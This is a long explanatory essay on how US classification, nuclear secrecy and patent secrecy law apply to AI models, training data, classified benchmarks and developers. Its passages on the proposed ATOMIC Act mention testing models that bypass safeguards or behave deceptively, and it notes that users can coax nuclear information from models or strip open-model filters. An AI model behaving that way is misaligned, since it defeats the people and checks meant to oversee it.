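# Disclosure limits for researchers on classified AI work, and the governance of secret AI capabilities

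## What classified information is and which parts of an AI system it can cover

Classified information is information a government has formally ordered people to protect because its disclosure could damage national security. In the United States, the president sets most of the rules by executive order. They apply to AI much as they apply to radar or code-breaking, with no separate regime for AI. The rules matter to AI researchers because the US military now runs commercial AI models on secret networks, the government tests such models against secret benchmarks, and the Pentagon has planned to train some of them on secret data.

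The legal meaning of "classified" is much narrower than the everyday one, which covers anything confidential or unpublished. A researcher who is told that a capable AI system they built is classified will want to know who decided this, what exactly has become secret (the program, its test scores, or the fact that it exists), and who may still be told about it.

### How information becomes classified

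Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), signed by President Obama, governs classified information and is still in force. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. In August 2026 he wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that this order defines the rules, and there is no sign of a replacement since. The White House issued two directives on AI in June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but neither amends the order.

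Original classification is the first decision to classify a piece of information, and it requires four conditions. First, the person deciding must have the authority, which is held by the president, the vice president, agency heads and named subordinates. A project manager or company lawyer cannot make a system classified by declaring it so. Second, the government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. This requirement, the government control test, decides most cases about private AI work. Third, the information must belong to one of eight subject categories. Fourth, the official must judge that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

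The expected damage also determines the level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The order has no scale for telling these apart, so much depends on the official's judgement. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must not classify at all, although nobody can enforce this second rule in court.

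Several of the eight categories can cover AI, although none mentions it. The widest is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could cover a training method. Another is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, which covers both a measurement of what a model can do to a computer network and a finding about how an attacker could subvert the model. A targeting tool would come under military plans and weapons systems, and a model that sorts intercepted messages would come under intelligence activities.

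Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This last rule might not protect much AI research. A general result about how neural networks learn is basic science by any ordinary standard. But in NSPM-11 the White House ranks AI among the most transformative technologies in the history of American national security, and an official who believes that can find a relation to security in a great deal of computer science.

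The markings on a classified document show the level, the name and position (or an identifier) of the official who decided, the agency, the reason, and the date or event at which classification ends. Classification lasts ten years by default and usually no more than twenty-five. Once an official has assigned a level, the information stays classified at that level even if the other markings are missing. A leak does not declassify it, even if the same facts appear in a newspaper.

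Sometimes nobody with authority has yet decided whether to classify a piece of information. If an agency's employee, contractor, licensee or grantee produces something they believe needs classification, they must protect it as though it were classified and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject. That agency then has 30 days to decide. This is probably the most important paragraph in the order for a university group on a defence grant whose model is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks.

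A researcher is more likely to encounter derivative classification, which needs no special authority. Anyone who restates, summarises or generates "in new form" information that is already classified must carry its markings over to the new material. Classification guides help people do this by listing the classified elements of a subject, with a level and a duration for each. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand when Obama signed the order, and described them as the system's detailed operating instructions. For example, a guide for a model that spots drones might classify the detection rate as Secret and leave the model's name unclassified. An engineer who puts the rate on a slide would then have to mark the slide Secret, but could use the name in an ordinary email.

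So "the system is classified" is usually shorthand for a list of elements, and the useful reply is to ask an official which guide applies. (Nuclear weapons information works differently. A statute makes it Restricted Data from the moment of its creation, and the executive order leaves that statute alone.)

### Who may see it

Under the order, a person must meet three conditions to have access to classified information. They must hold a clearance, which is an official finding that they may receive classified information up to a stated level. They must have signed a secrecy agreement with the government. They must also have a need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the specific information for an authorised government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret documents, or even Confidential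 ones from another project.

The order lets agencies waive need to know for historians and some former senior officials, but it has no such waiver for inventors. A researcher who leaves a project after their work becomes classified could lose access to later results from a system they designed.

A special access programme has tighter rules than the classification level of its information would ordinarily require. Unless the president authorises someone else, only a few officials can create one, including the secretaries of state, defence, energy and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. They can do so only if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal access criteria are not enough. The number of people with access is meant to be "reasonably small". The programme's existence may be classified,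 so a cleared AI researcher could work in the same building without knowing about it.

### Restrictions that are not classification

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. A typical example would be an agency's internal report on security flaws in a chatbot it has bought. People need a lawful government purpose to read CUI, but they do not need a security clearance.

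People need permission to send export-controlled technology abroad or, in some cases, to share it with foreigners at home. The technology need not be secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced AI models with sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. If a government put a model under such a control, the developer might keep selling access to it at home but need permission to send a copy to a laboratory abroad.

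A trade secret is information that a company protects because its competitors lack it. The obvious AI example is the weights of an unreleased commercial model (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces). The owner of a trade secret can publish it at any time, which no holder of classified information may do. The government can also be the party that agrees to keep information confidential. In Executive Order 14409, the White House asks developers to let agencies examine certain models for up to 30 days before the developers give them to other trusted partners, and it makes that access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements.

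### Secrets in AI tools

A researcher can also breach the rules just by typing restricted text into an AI assistant. Notice 2026-01 of 30 March (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency personnel from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment without the right accreditation. An official who pastes a passage into a public chatbot to ask whether it looks classified may therefore be making an unauthorized disclosure.

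ISOO advises agencies to consult their information and security chiefs, CUI managers and classification staff about systems that might qualify. It also distinguishes "open" AI systems, which adapt to input from users and the outside world, from "closed" systems, which stay the same until a developer changes them. Systems it calls "asymmetric" take in outside information but do not pass the user's text beyond the session or some other set boundary.

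ISOO offers these definitions to aid discussion and attaches no separate permission to any of them. They fit language models rather poorly, because ISOO describes closed systems as giving consistent output for identical inputs, while a chatbot with fixed weights often answers the same question in different ways. A closed system is also not necessarily safe for secrets. If it runs on a vendor's ordinary servers, the text still leaves the agency, and the prohibition applies.

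The notice is about information that people put into a tool. It does not address when a tool itself becomes classified, for instance after training on secret reports. Answering that question requires applying the 2009 order to each part of the AI system separately.

### The parts of an AI system that can be secret separately

In NSPM-11, the White House defines an "AI technology stack" that runs from chips and data centres through data pipelines and models to security measures and applications. The 2009 order similarly divides documents into parts, requiring agencies to indicate which portions are classified and which are not. For an AI system, the divisions that matter most are the training data, the weights, the methods, the test results, the uses, and the fact that the system exists.

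Training data is the easiest case. A file of surveillance reports that was Secret before a model was trained on it is still Secret afterwards. The status of the weights is harder to determine. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a March 2026 plan to combine a copy of a company's model with classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a clearance to see it. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes MIT Technology Review's warning that intelligence could become embedded in the models.

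If so, the trained copy would plausibly be derivatively classified, because its weights would hold classified information "in new form". A file of weights also fits the order's definition of a document, which covers recorded information in any medium. But the order's drafters did not have such models in mind in 2009, and it is unclear how much of a report a model must retain before its weights count as restating it. A cautious agency would presumably protect the whole file at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it. The company's original copy was not trained on the data, so its status would not change and the company could go on selling it.

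A method can be classified even if the model built with it is not. For example, a team might use a classified technique to make a model resist tampering, then deploy the model on an unclassified network. The rule on basic research is most relevant to methods, since many training methods are general mathematics with no particular military content.

The split between public and secret is most familiar in how models are used. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran in unclassified ones. By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with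 AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). Anyone can subscribe to these models, but an analyst's questions to one of them about a target, and its answers, can be Top Secret.

Test results can be secret even when the model is sold to the public, and Executive Order 14409 makes this official policy. It directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that both the benchmarks and the thresholds are classified. Two months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order does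 not publicly define a covered frontier model, and objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it.

Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". To read a classified assessment, an employee would need a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know, even if the assessment covered a publicly available model that they had helped to build. Whether officials can classify the results of the company's own tests depends on the government control test.

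The same programme also produced the framework under which companies submit their models. Constantin reported that the framework was unclassified but unpublished, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it was still unpublished. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the small government division that assesses new AI products had stopped publishing its research. Withholding a paper does not make it classified, so the levels and access rules of the 2009 order do not apply to it, although its authors may have other duties of confidence.

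An official can also classify the fact that a system exists. When someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any if their existence or nonexistence is itself classified. It is also common for the existence of something to be public while its contents are classified. NSPM-11, for example, openly announces a classified annex, due within 90 days.

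Even when individual facts about an AI system are unclassified, officials may classify a compilation of them if together they reveal something that meets the standards for classification and that no single fact reveals. For example, the name of a model, the unit that bought it, the date its servers arrived and the language of its training data might each be harmless, but together they could show which country's messages the unit has begun to read.

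## When the government can classify an AI system it did not build

Under the White House's 2009 order, the US government can classify an AI system it did not build only if the information in question is "owned by, produced by or for", or "under the control of" the government. Danger alone is not enough, so the order gives officials no power to classify a model written by a programmer with no government ties, even if the model could shut down a power grid.

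### The words of the test

"Owned by" covers weights that a contractor has signed over to an agency, but not a model that the agency only has a licence to run. "Produced by" covers the work of government employees.

The phrase "produced for" matters most to AI companies, because a company can keep the commercial rights to something and still have produced it for the government. The order does not specify how much of the work the government must have requested or paid for. A firm that the army pays to build a drone detector has clearly produced the detector for the government. It is less clear whether a general training technique that the firm's engineers discovered during the project also counts.

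The rule that implements the order defines "control" as the authority of the agency "that originates information", or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. The definition appears in *Reporting and Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The order itself does not define the term, but an earlier one, Executive Order 12958 of 1995, included the same definition in its text.

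On a plain reading, an agency must have originated information before it can control it, so this part of the test adds little for private work. But "control" can have a broader meaning. For requests to see CIA records, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* includes any authority the CIA has under a statute or legal privilege to regulate access to a record, whoever originated it. An official who borrowed that meaning might argue that export control law gives the government control over a private model. The narrow reading seems stronger, because it comes from the rule written for the order and because the broad one would let officials classify a large share of the country's advanced technology. The answer is less certain when a company signs a contract that lets an agency decide who may see the company's own information.

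Companies that already do classified work have some further protection, because taking on one secret project does not expose all their research to classification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, information that a contractor creates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it meets two conditions. It must incorporate classified information that the contractor had already received, and the government must at least partly own it, have had it produced, or control it.

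### How private work comes under the test

The government's clearest way to classify an AI system it did not build is through a classified contract. The agency must give the contractor a specification identifying the classified elements of the work, and the agency makes the final decision about what the specification includes. When the contract ends, the contractor must return whatever the government supplied or was due to receive, but it may keep copies of government material for two years unless the agency objects.

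The order does not settle whether a professor with a government grant but no such contract produces research "for" the government. However, it requires grantees to submit information they think needs classification, so the drafters evidently expected some grant-funded work to qualify.

Buying a model gives the government much less control over it. The government generally acquires licence rights in technical data and software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Protecting Your Proprietary Rights*. If a company developed the technical data entirely at its own expense, the government may usually use the data internally but, with narrow exceptions, may not pass it to others. An agency with such a licence has no say over who else the seller supplies, so it has no good claim to control the product. It can still classify its own questions to the model, its settings, and any version it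 adapts for secret work.

Purchases like this are becoming common. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told technology executives in February 2026 that the military aimed to deploy advanced models on both unclassified and classified systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its June memorandum says that agencies are to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products. An agency could therefore make a classified version of a model that anyone can download, while the public keeps using the original.

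### Training on classified data

In March, MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies train models on classified data, citing a defence official who spoke on background. Models such as Claude were already helping to analyse targets in Iran, but they had not been trained on classified data. The official expected this training to make them more accurate at certain tasks. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data.

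A copy trained in this way would easily meet the control test, because the company would have produced it for the Pentagon from the Pentagon's own data. This would be true no matter who owned the weights, so a company could hold every commercial right in them and still be unable to show them to most of its staff.

The order's paperwork requirements are hard to apply to such a model. Anyone who derives new material from several classified sources must list them and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. For a model trained on a hundred thousand reports, the list would be the whole training set, and a single report with a 25-year term would keep the model secret for 25 years. It is also hard to see how anyone could mark the classified portions of a file of weights, since training spreads information from each report across many weights.

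The model's answers would raise the same problem. An analyst who asked a harmless question could not easily tell whether the reply paraphrased a Top Secret source, so a cautious agency would probably treat every answer as classified until someone had checked it. The company would have a similar problem using those answers to improve its public model, because any secrets in them would stay classified in their new form. It could more easily reuse general lessons about how to run the training in its unclassified work, unless the contract's specification listed them.

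### What compulsory powers could add

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders, and lets the government demand information from industry. It does not give the government power to classify, but its use could change the facts to which the control test applies. If the government ordered a company to build a military version of its model, the company would have produced that version for the government, just as if it had volunteered. An order to supply an existing model would be closer to a forced sale of a licence, and would not change the status of the company's own weights.

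A demand for information falls between the two. A report that a company writes because an agency demanded it is arguably "produced for" the government, but the company had already produced the underlying test results for itself.

The government would satisfy the first part of the test if it took ownership of a model outright, but this would be much harder to do. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1952 steel seizure case that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires compensation for property the government takes, and the court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this can include trade secrets. Taking a leading company's best model would therefore require a statute and a great deal of money. Even then, officials could not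 retrieve copies that the company had already released.

### Three developers

Suppose three developers each train a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and an official with the right authority believes disclosure would damage national security. The first developer works alone and has no tie to the government. The second is a start-up with a classified defence contract. The third is a company that has no classified contract, but the NSA has tested its model.

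| Developer | Weights | Method | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | No | No | No |
| Start-up with a defence contract | Yes for a version made under the contract, if the specification covers it or it learned from classified data; no for the earlier commercial version | Yes if the start-up developed it under the contract and the specification covers it; otherwise rarely | Yes for tests under the contract that the specification covers; no for ordinary commercial tests |
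| Company whose model the NSA tested | No | No | Yes for the NSA's results; no for the company's own, unless they draw on classified material |

An official may ask a researcher who built a model alone to keep quiet about it, but cannot classify the model by executive order (the nuclear and patent statutes work differently). The government could classify it if she sold it outright to an agency. If she only sent the agency a copy for evaluation, the agency could classify its own findings, but her copy would stay unclassified. If she had trained the model on leaked classified reports, whatever the weights retained of those reports would still be classified, though her own contribution would not.

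The start-up's difficulty is keeping the two kinds of work apart. An engineer might read a classified report on how a foreign network is defended, then improve the commercial product a month later. If the improved product contains facts from the report, it incorporates classified information. It arguably does not if the engineer has only become better at choosing which problems to work on, but the start-up might struggle to prove this without dated records of who worked on what.

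The third company can normally publish the results of tests it designed and ran itself, because it produced those results for its own purposes. The NSA's results and the questions in its classified benchmarks belong to the government. If the company ran those questions itself, its scores could reveal classified information.

The hardest case is when a company that is also a cleared contractor independently finds a weakness that the NSA has already classified. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to classify information that officials have "previously identified as classified", even if they originated it outside a classified contract. But the same paragraph repeats that only information meeting the control test can be classified. The better reading is probably that the discovery belongs to the company and is not classified. Its cleared staff would still take a risk by publishing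 without asking, because they could confirm a secret they had learned officially.

### Limits on classification

Even when information passes the control test, the White House's order forbids officials to classify it in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay its release when it needs no protection.

These rules depend on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. Suppose a military targeting model fails a safety test. The result embarrasses the agency, but it might also show an enemy how to fool the model. An official could truthfully cite that risk as a reason to classify the result while caring mostly about the embarrassment.

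The ban on classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security" has a further weakness for AI, because much AI research is not basic. The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), a guide for Pentagon officials who vet research proposals, defines basic research as work primarily meant to learn about the foundations of phenomena, and applied research as work aimed at a specific practical goal. By that standard, a study of why neural networks generalise would be basic, but an effort to make a model better at finding software flaws would be applied.

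Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently break the classification rules can face a reprimand, suspension, removal or the loss of their authority to classify. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, but it does not affect constitutional rights.

An authorised holder, meaning someone who meets all the conditions for access, may challenge a classification in good faith. Agencies must provide an impartial review, protect the challenger from retribution, and explain the right to appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. An inventor without a clearance cannot use this procedure, even to dispute the classification of their own work.

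A contractor first asks the contracting agency for a remedy, then submits a formal written challenge with reasons. If it has no written answer after 60 days, it can ask the agency that oversees its security for help. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal to the panel. Meanwhile, it must protect the information at the assigned or proposed level, whichever is higher. For a start-up waiting to sell a product, most of the harm could come from the delay.

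### Directive 189 and fundamental research

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, is another safeguard for federally funded researchers. Officials at the time feared that the Soviet bloc was taking military technology from American laboratories, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss.

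Reagan's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, sets the policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires the government to control federally funded fundamental research, it must do so by classifying it. Agencies must decide whether to classify research before they award a grant or contract, and must review their awards periodically.

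The directive thus protects researchers from vague restrictions but not from classification. It also allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the period, called a loophole. Export control law is the obvious example.

In 1985, the American Institute of Physics pointed out in its magazine *Physics Today* that the policy could in principle cover open research in corporate laboratories. This would help few of today's AI companies, which keep much of their best work proprietary and pay for it themselves. Their main protection is the control test.

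The directive remains in use. Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defence, reaffirmed it in a memo reported by the Federation of American Scientists, calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when security requires control. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concluded that the directive's principles still "largely govern" federal research policy, and noted that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found in 2024 that those principles were still valid. The Department of War's 2026 matrix takes its definition of fundamental research from the directive. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) described American research as open and promised to roll back over-classification that keeps people from taking part.

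Recent restrictions mostly concern whom researchers work with, so a researcher could lose funding over a collaborator and still be free to publish the results. In *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the Department of War announced a ban on fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies and more vetting of the people it funds. By April its awards also prohibited collaboration with any entity on a US restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026).

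The controlled unclassified information category threatens publication more directly. In a 2019 report cited by the National Academies, JASON urged the National Science Foundation to discourage using this category to put intermediate boundaries around fundamental research. Such boundaries would restrict results without the formal decision that the directive requires.

### How universities handle classified work

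AIP predicted in 1985 that many universities would give up a project if the government classified it. Secrecy conflicts with much of what a university does, since students need to publish theses and colleagues need to examine each other's results.

Arizona State University's *Classified Research* (1986), which the university revised in March 2026, nearly bans classified research on campus that limits access to a facility. A project must pass several tests to be allowed. It must need facilities or people unique to the university, and it must provide a critical public service during an emergency. Students may not use the work towards a degree, and the university will not count it in decisions on tenure, promotion or pay. A faculty committee reviews each proposal without seeing the classified details. Staff may still do classified work off campus as outside consultants or while on leave.

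The University of Washington is more open to classified research. It holds a government clearance as a defence contractor, according to its page *Classified or Restricted Research* (2016, updated February 2026). A researcher there must get approval from a faculty council before the university accepts a classified contract. The university's security officer must also confirm that the project has cleared staff and suitable facilities, and the researcher needs a completed Form DD 254, which specifies the contract's classified elements.

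These procedures work best when everyone knows at the start that a project will be secret. An AI group might instead begin with an open grant and find two years later that its model has a capability the funding agency wants to classify. If the university refuses classified work, the group might have to stop or move the project, and a doctoral student could lose the central chapter of a thesis.

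## How nuclear law and patent law can make private AI work secret

The government control test limits only what officials can classify by executive order. Congress has gone further in two statutes, which cover information that the government neither owns nor controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make nuclear weapons information secret even if a private person worked it out alone. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application. These laws affect a private AI developer only if a model deals with nuclear weapons or nuclear material, or if someone applies for a patent.

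### What counts as Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act calls its secret information Restricted Data. The definition, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) repeats, covers "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

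The definition of Restricted Data depends only on the subject of the information, with no exception for private authors or for people who work from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to act to make it secret.

The Department of Energy's current rules are less absolute. The department presumes that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until its classification director decides. But if a private person generated the information outside a government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not give details.

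A private discovery's status is unclear until the secretary decides. On the born-secret reading, it is already Restricted Data and the secretary only confirms this. But under the rules the department "may classify" private information, which suggests that the information is not secret until someone classifies it. A cautious developer would assume that the discovery is already secret, because the criminal statute does not mention the secretary's decision.

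The rules also contain presumptions that matter for AI. Officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in making nuclear material are Restricted Data. They presume that mathematics, theoretical physics and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified. The director must also consider whether the information would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility.

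The main offence applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", according to the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*. A person who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe it would be used that way, the maximum is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2274*. Another offence, set out in OpenJurist's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, requires no such intent or belief, but it covers current and former government staff, contractors and licensees. A developer with no such tie could be liable under it only through a conspiracy.

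### The Progressive case

The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the Act. The government tried this in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland prepared an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced the design together from public information. Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government conceded that the nuclear science was in the public domain, but argued that nobody had previously disclosed some of its concepts together.

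In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the magazine from publishing until the court could fully decide the case. This was a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to allow these. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. It held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity, which the government had not overcome. The Court had long accepted possible exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

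Warren thought Morland's article differed from the Pentagon Papers because it contained technical information about a weapon rather than history. The Atomic Energy Act also authorised an injunction in 1979, while no statute had done so in 1971. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

The magazine appealed. That September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much the same information. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article.

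No higher court has therefore decided whether the government can use the Act to silence a private person who worked out a secret independently. Nor have the courts settled how much it matters that Congress authorised the injunction. If the First Amendment forbids a restraint, a statute cannot make it constitutional. But some of the justices in 1971 stressed the lack of a statute, so a court today might give the government more leeway under the Act than the government had then.

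### SILEX

The government had designed and classified hydrogen bombs decades before Morland wrote about them. Classifying a private company's invention is a bigger step. The best-documented example is SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems began developing it in 1992, and USEC, an American enrichment company, bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the secretary had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. The notice is a few sentences long and does not identify the parts.

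Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted an official who called the process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it. The decision therefore shows that the government will use this power, but not that the power would survive a court challenge. An enrichment company needs the government's approval for much of what it does, so it has little reason to fight over secrecy. An AI start-up that wanted to publish or sell its model might well go to court.

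Secrecy News later reported that a Department of Energy official remembered at least one case besides SILEX, involving a similar laser technology. It also reported that a former official recalled the government treating some of KMS Fusion's private laser fusion work as classified in the early 1970s. In a notice published in 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. One can imagine the government similarly telling AI developers to report any model that can design a weapon.

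The requirement that the secretary decide personally is less secure than the Act because it comes from a regulation, which the department adopted in 1998 after public-interest groups criticised the classification of private information. In May 2026 the department issued a rule to put expiry dates on many of its regulations (Department of Energy, 2026). The rule was due to take effect in July unless objections led the department to withdraw it. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* lists the nuclear classification rules among those that would lapse after five years without an extension. The Act's broad definition would remain in force even if they lapsed.

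### Whether the Act covers AI models

Suppose a company trains a model on public text, using no government secrets, then finds that a determined user can get it to give detailed instructions for a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may still apply, certainly to the model's answers and perhaps to its weights.

They begin with the definition of Restricted Data, which covers data no matter who created it. The Progressive case suggests that a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, and language models combine public facts all the time. They see "a high chance" of liability if a model outputs nuclear information this way. They add that the government could subpoena a developer in order to evaluate a model's outputs.

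They argue that the weights might also be born secret if people can retrieve the information from them. They distinguish between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which users reach only through the company's servers. The company can filter a closed model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filters on an open model are much easier to remove.

The developer would also need to have had reason to believe the data would be used to cause harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren more or less assumed this once the government had shown that Morland's information was dangerous. AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon help people build nuclear and other weapons, so a prosecutor could cite those warnings as evidence against them.

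The argument from the definition is sound, because the definition does not exempt a machine's output and the department's rules expressly allow it to classify private information. The criminal statute also lists a "model" among the things that can incorporate Restricted Data, although Congress presumably meant a physical model.

The claim about liability is weaker. As Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, the Progressive ruling does not bind other courts. The magazine's editors also knew what they would publish, whereas a company that releases a model does not know what it will produce for users. A general warning about future models is poor evidence that a company had reason to believe this particular data would cause harm. A test in which the model produced a working design would be much better evidence.

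The distinction between open and closed models also seems to conflate whether a model's weights contain a secret with whether the company discloses it. If the weights contain Restricted Data, a filter can stop the company from disclosing it but does not remove it from the weights.

How the model knows the answer probably matters more. Weights that reproduce a particular secret design are much like a document that contains it. If a model has instead learned a great deal of physics and works out a design when asked, its weights are more like a physics library. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work. The courses he had taken remained unclassified. Officials presume that physics and mathematics are unclassified, so they would have a much stronger case for treating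 such a model's answers as secret than for treating its weights as secret. Some cases will fall in between, and nobody has a good method for telling how much of an answer a model remembered.

### Testing for nuclear secrets

Staff at a developer that tests a model for this danger cannot tell whether an alarming answer is correct unless they know the secret. People who do know it must not confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that they find in the open literature. If the answer is correct, a tester who emails it to a colleague might be disclosing Restricted Data. A positive result could also give the company the "reason to believe" that it previously lacked, so a company may be legally safer if it does not test.

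The obvious solution is to test with the government's help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has worked with the AI company Anthropic on a tool to detect whether an AI system provides dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*. Zhang and Henderson accept that informal contacts may be enough for a few big companies, but they want clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can also use.

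A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would formalise testing for the largest developers. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced it on 27 July. The House referred it to its science committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9965 (119th)* (2026).

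Under the bill, the Department of Energy's national laboratories would test advanced models for seven years, looking for any that generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) says the bill covers developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. These developers would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information, and the department would report to Congress every year. Deseret News describes the coverage criteria slightly differently, as either that investment or an enormous amount of computing power.

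The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data", so its sponsors evidently think, as Zhang and Henderson do, that a model can generate such data. But an unpassed bill is no authority on what the 1954 Act means. Maloy and Jacobs describe a testing programme, not a new power to classify models, but the tests could still produce secrets. If a laboratory confirmed that a model's bomb design would work, that finding would be sensitive, and the company might need cleared staff to learn why its model had failed the test.

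An aide to Maloy told Deseret News that testing the biggest developers would in effect test the smaller ones, because many small models learn from the outputs of large ones. This argument is only partly convincing, because a small developer could also train a model on nuclear engineering texts or strip the safeguards from an open model, and the laboratories would never see the result.

### How a secrecy order works

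Patent law covers a much wider range of technology than nuclear law, but only after someone files an application. Congress first allowed patent secrecy in 1917, but only in wartime. The 1951 Act extended it to peacetime, and *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) criticizes Congress for never explaining why peacetime secrecy was needed. President Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency kept existing orders in force without review until 1979.

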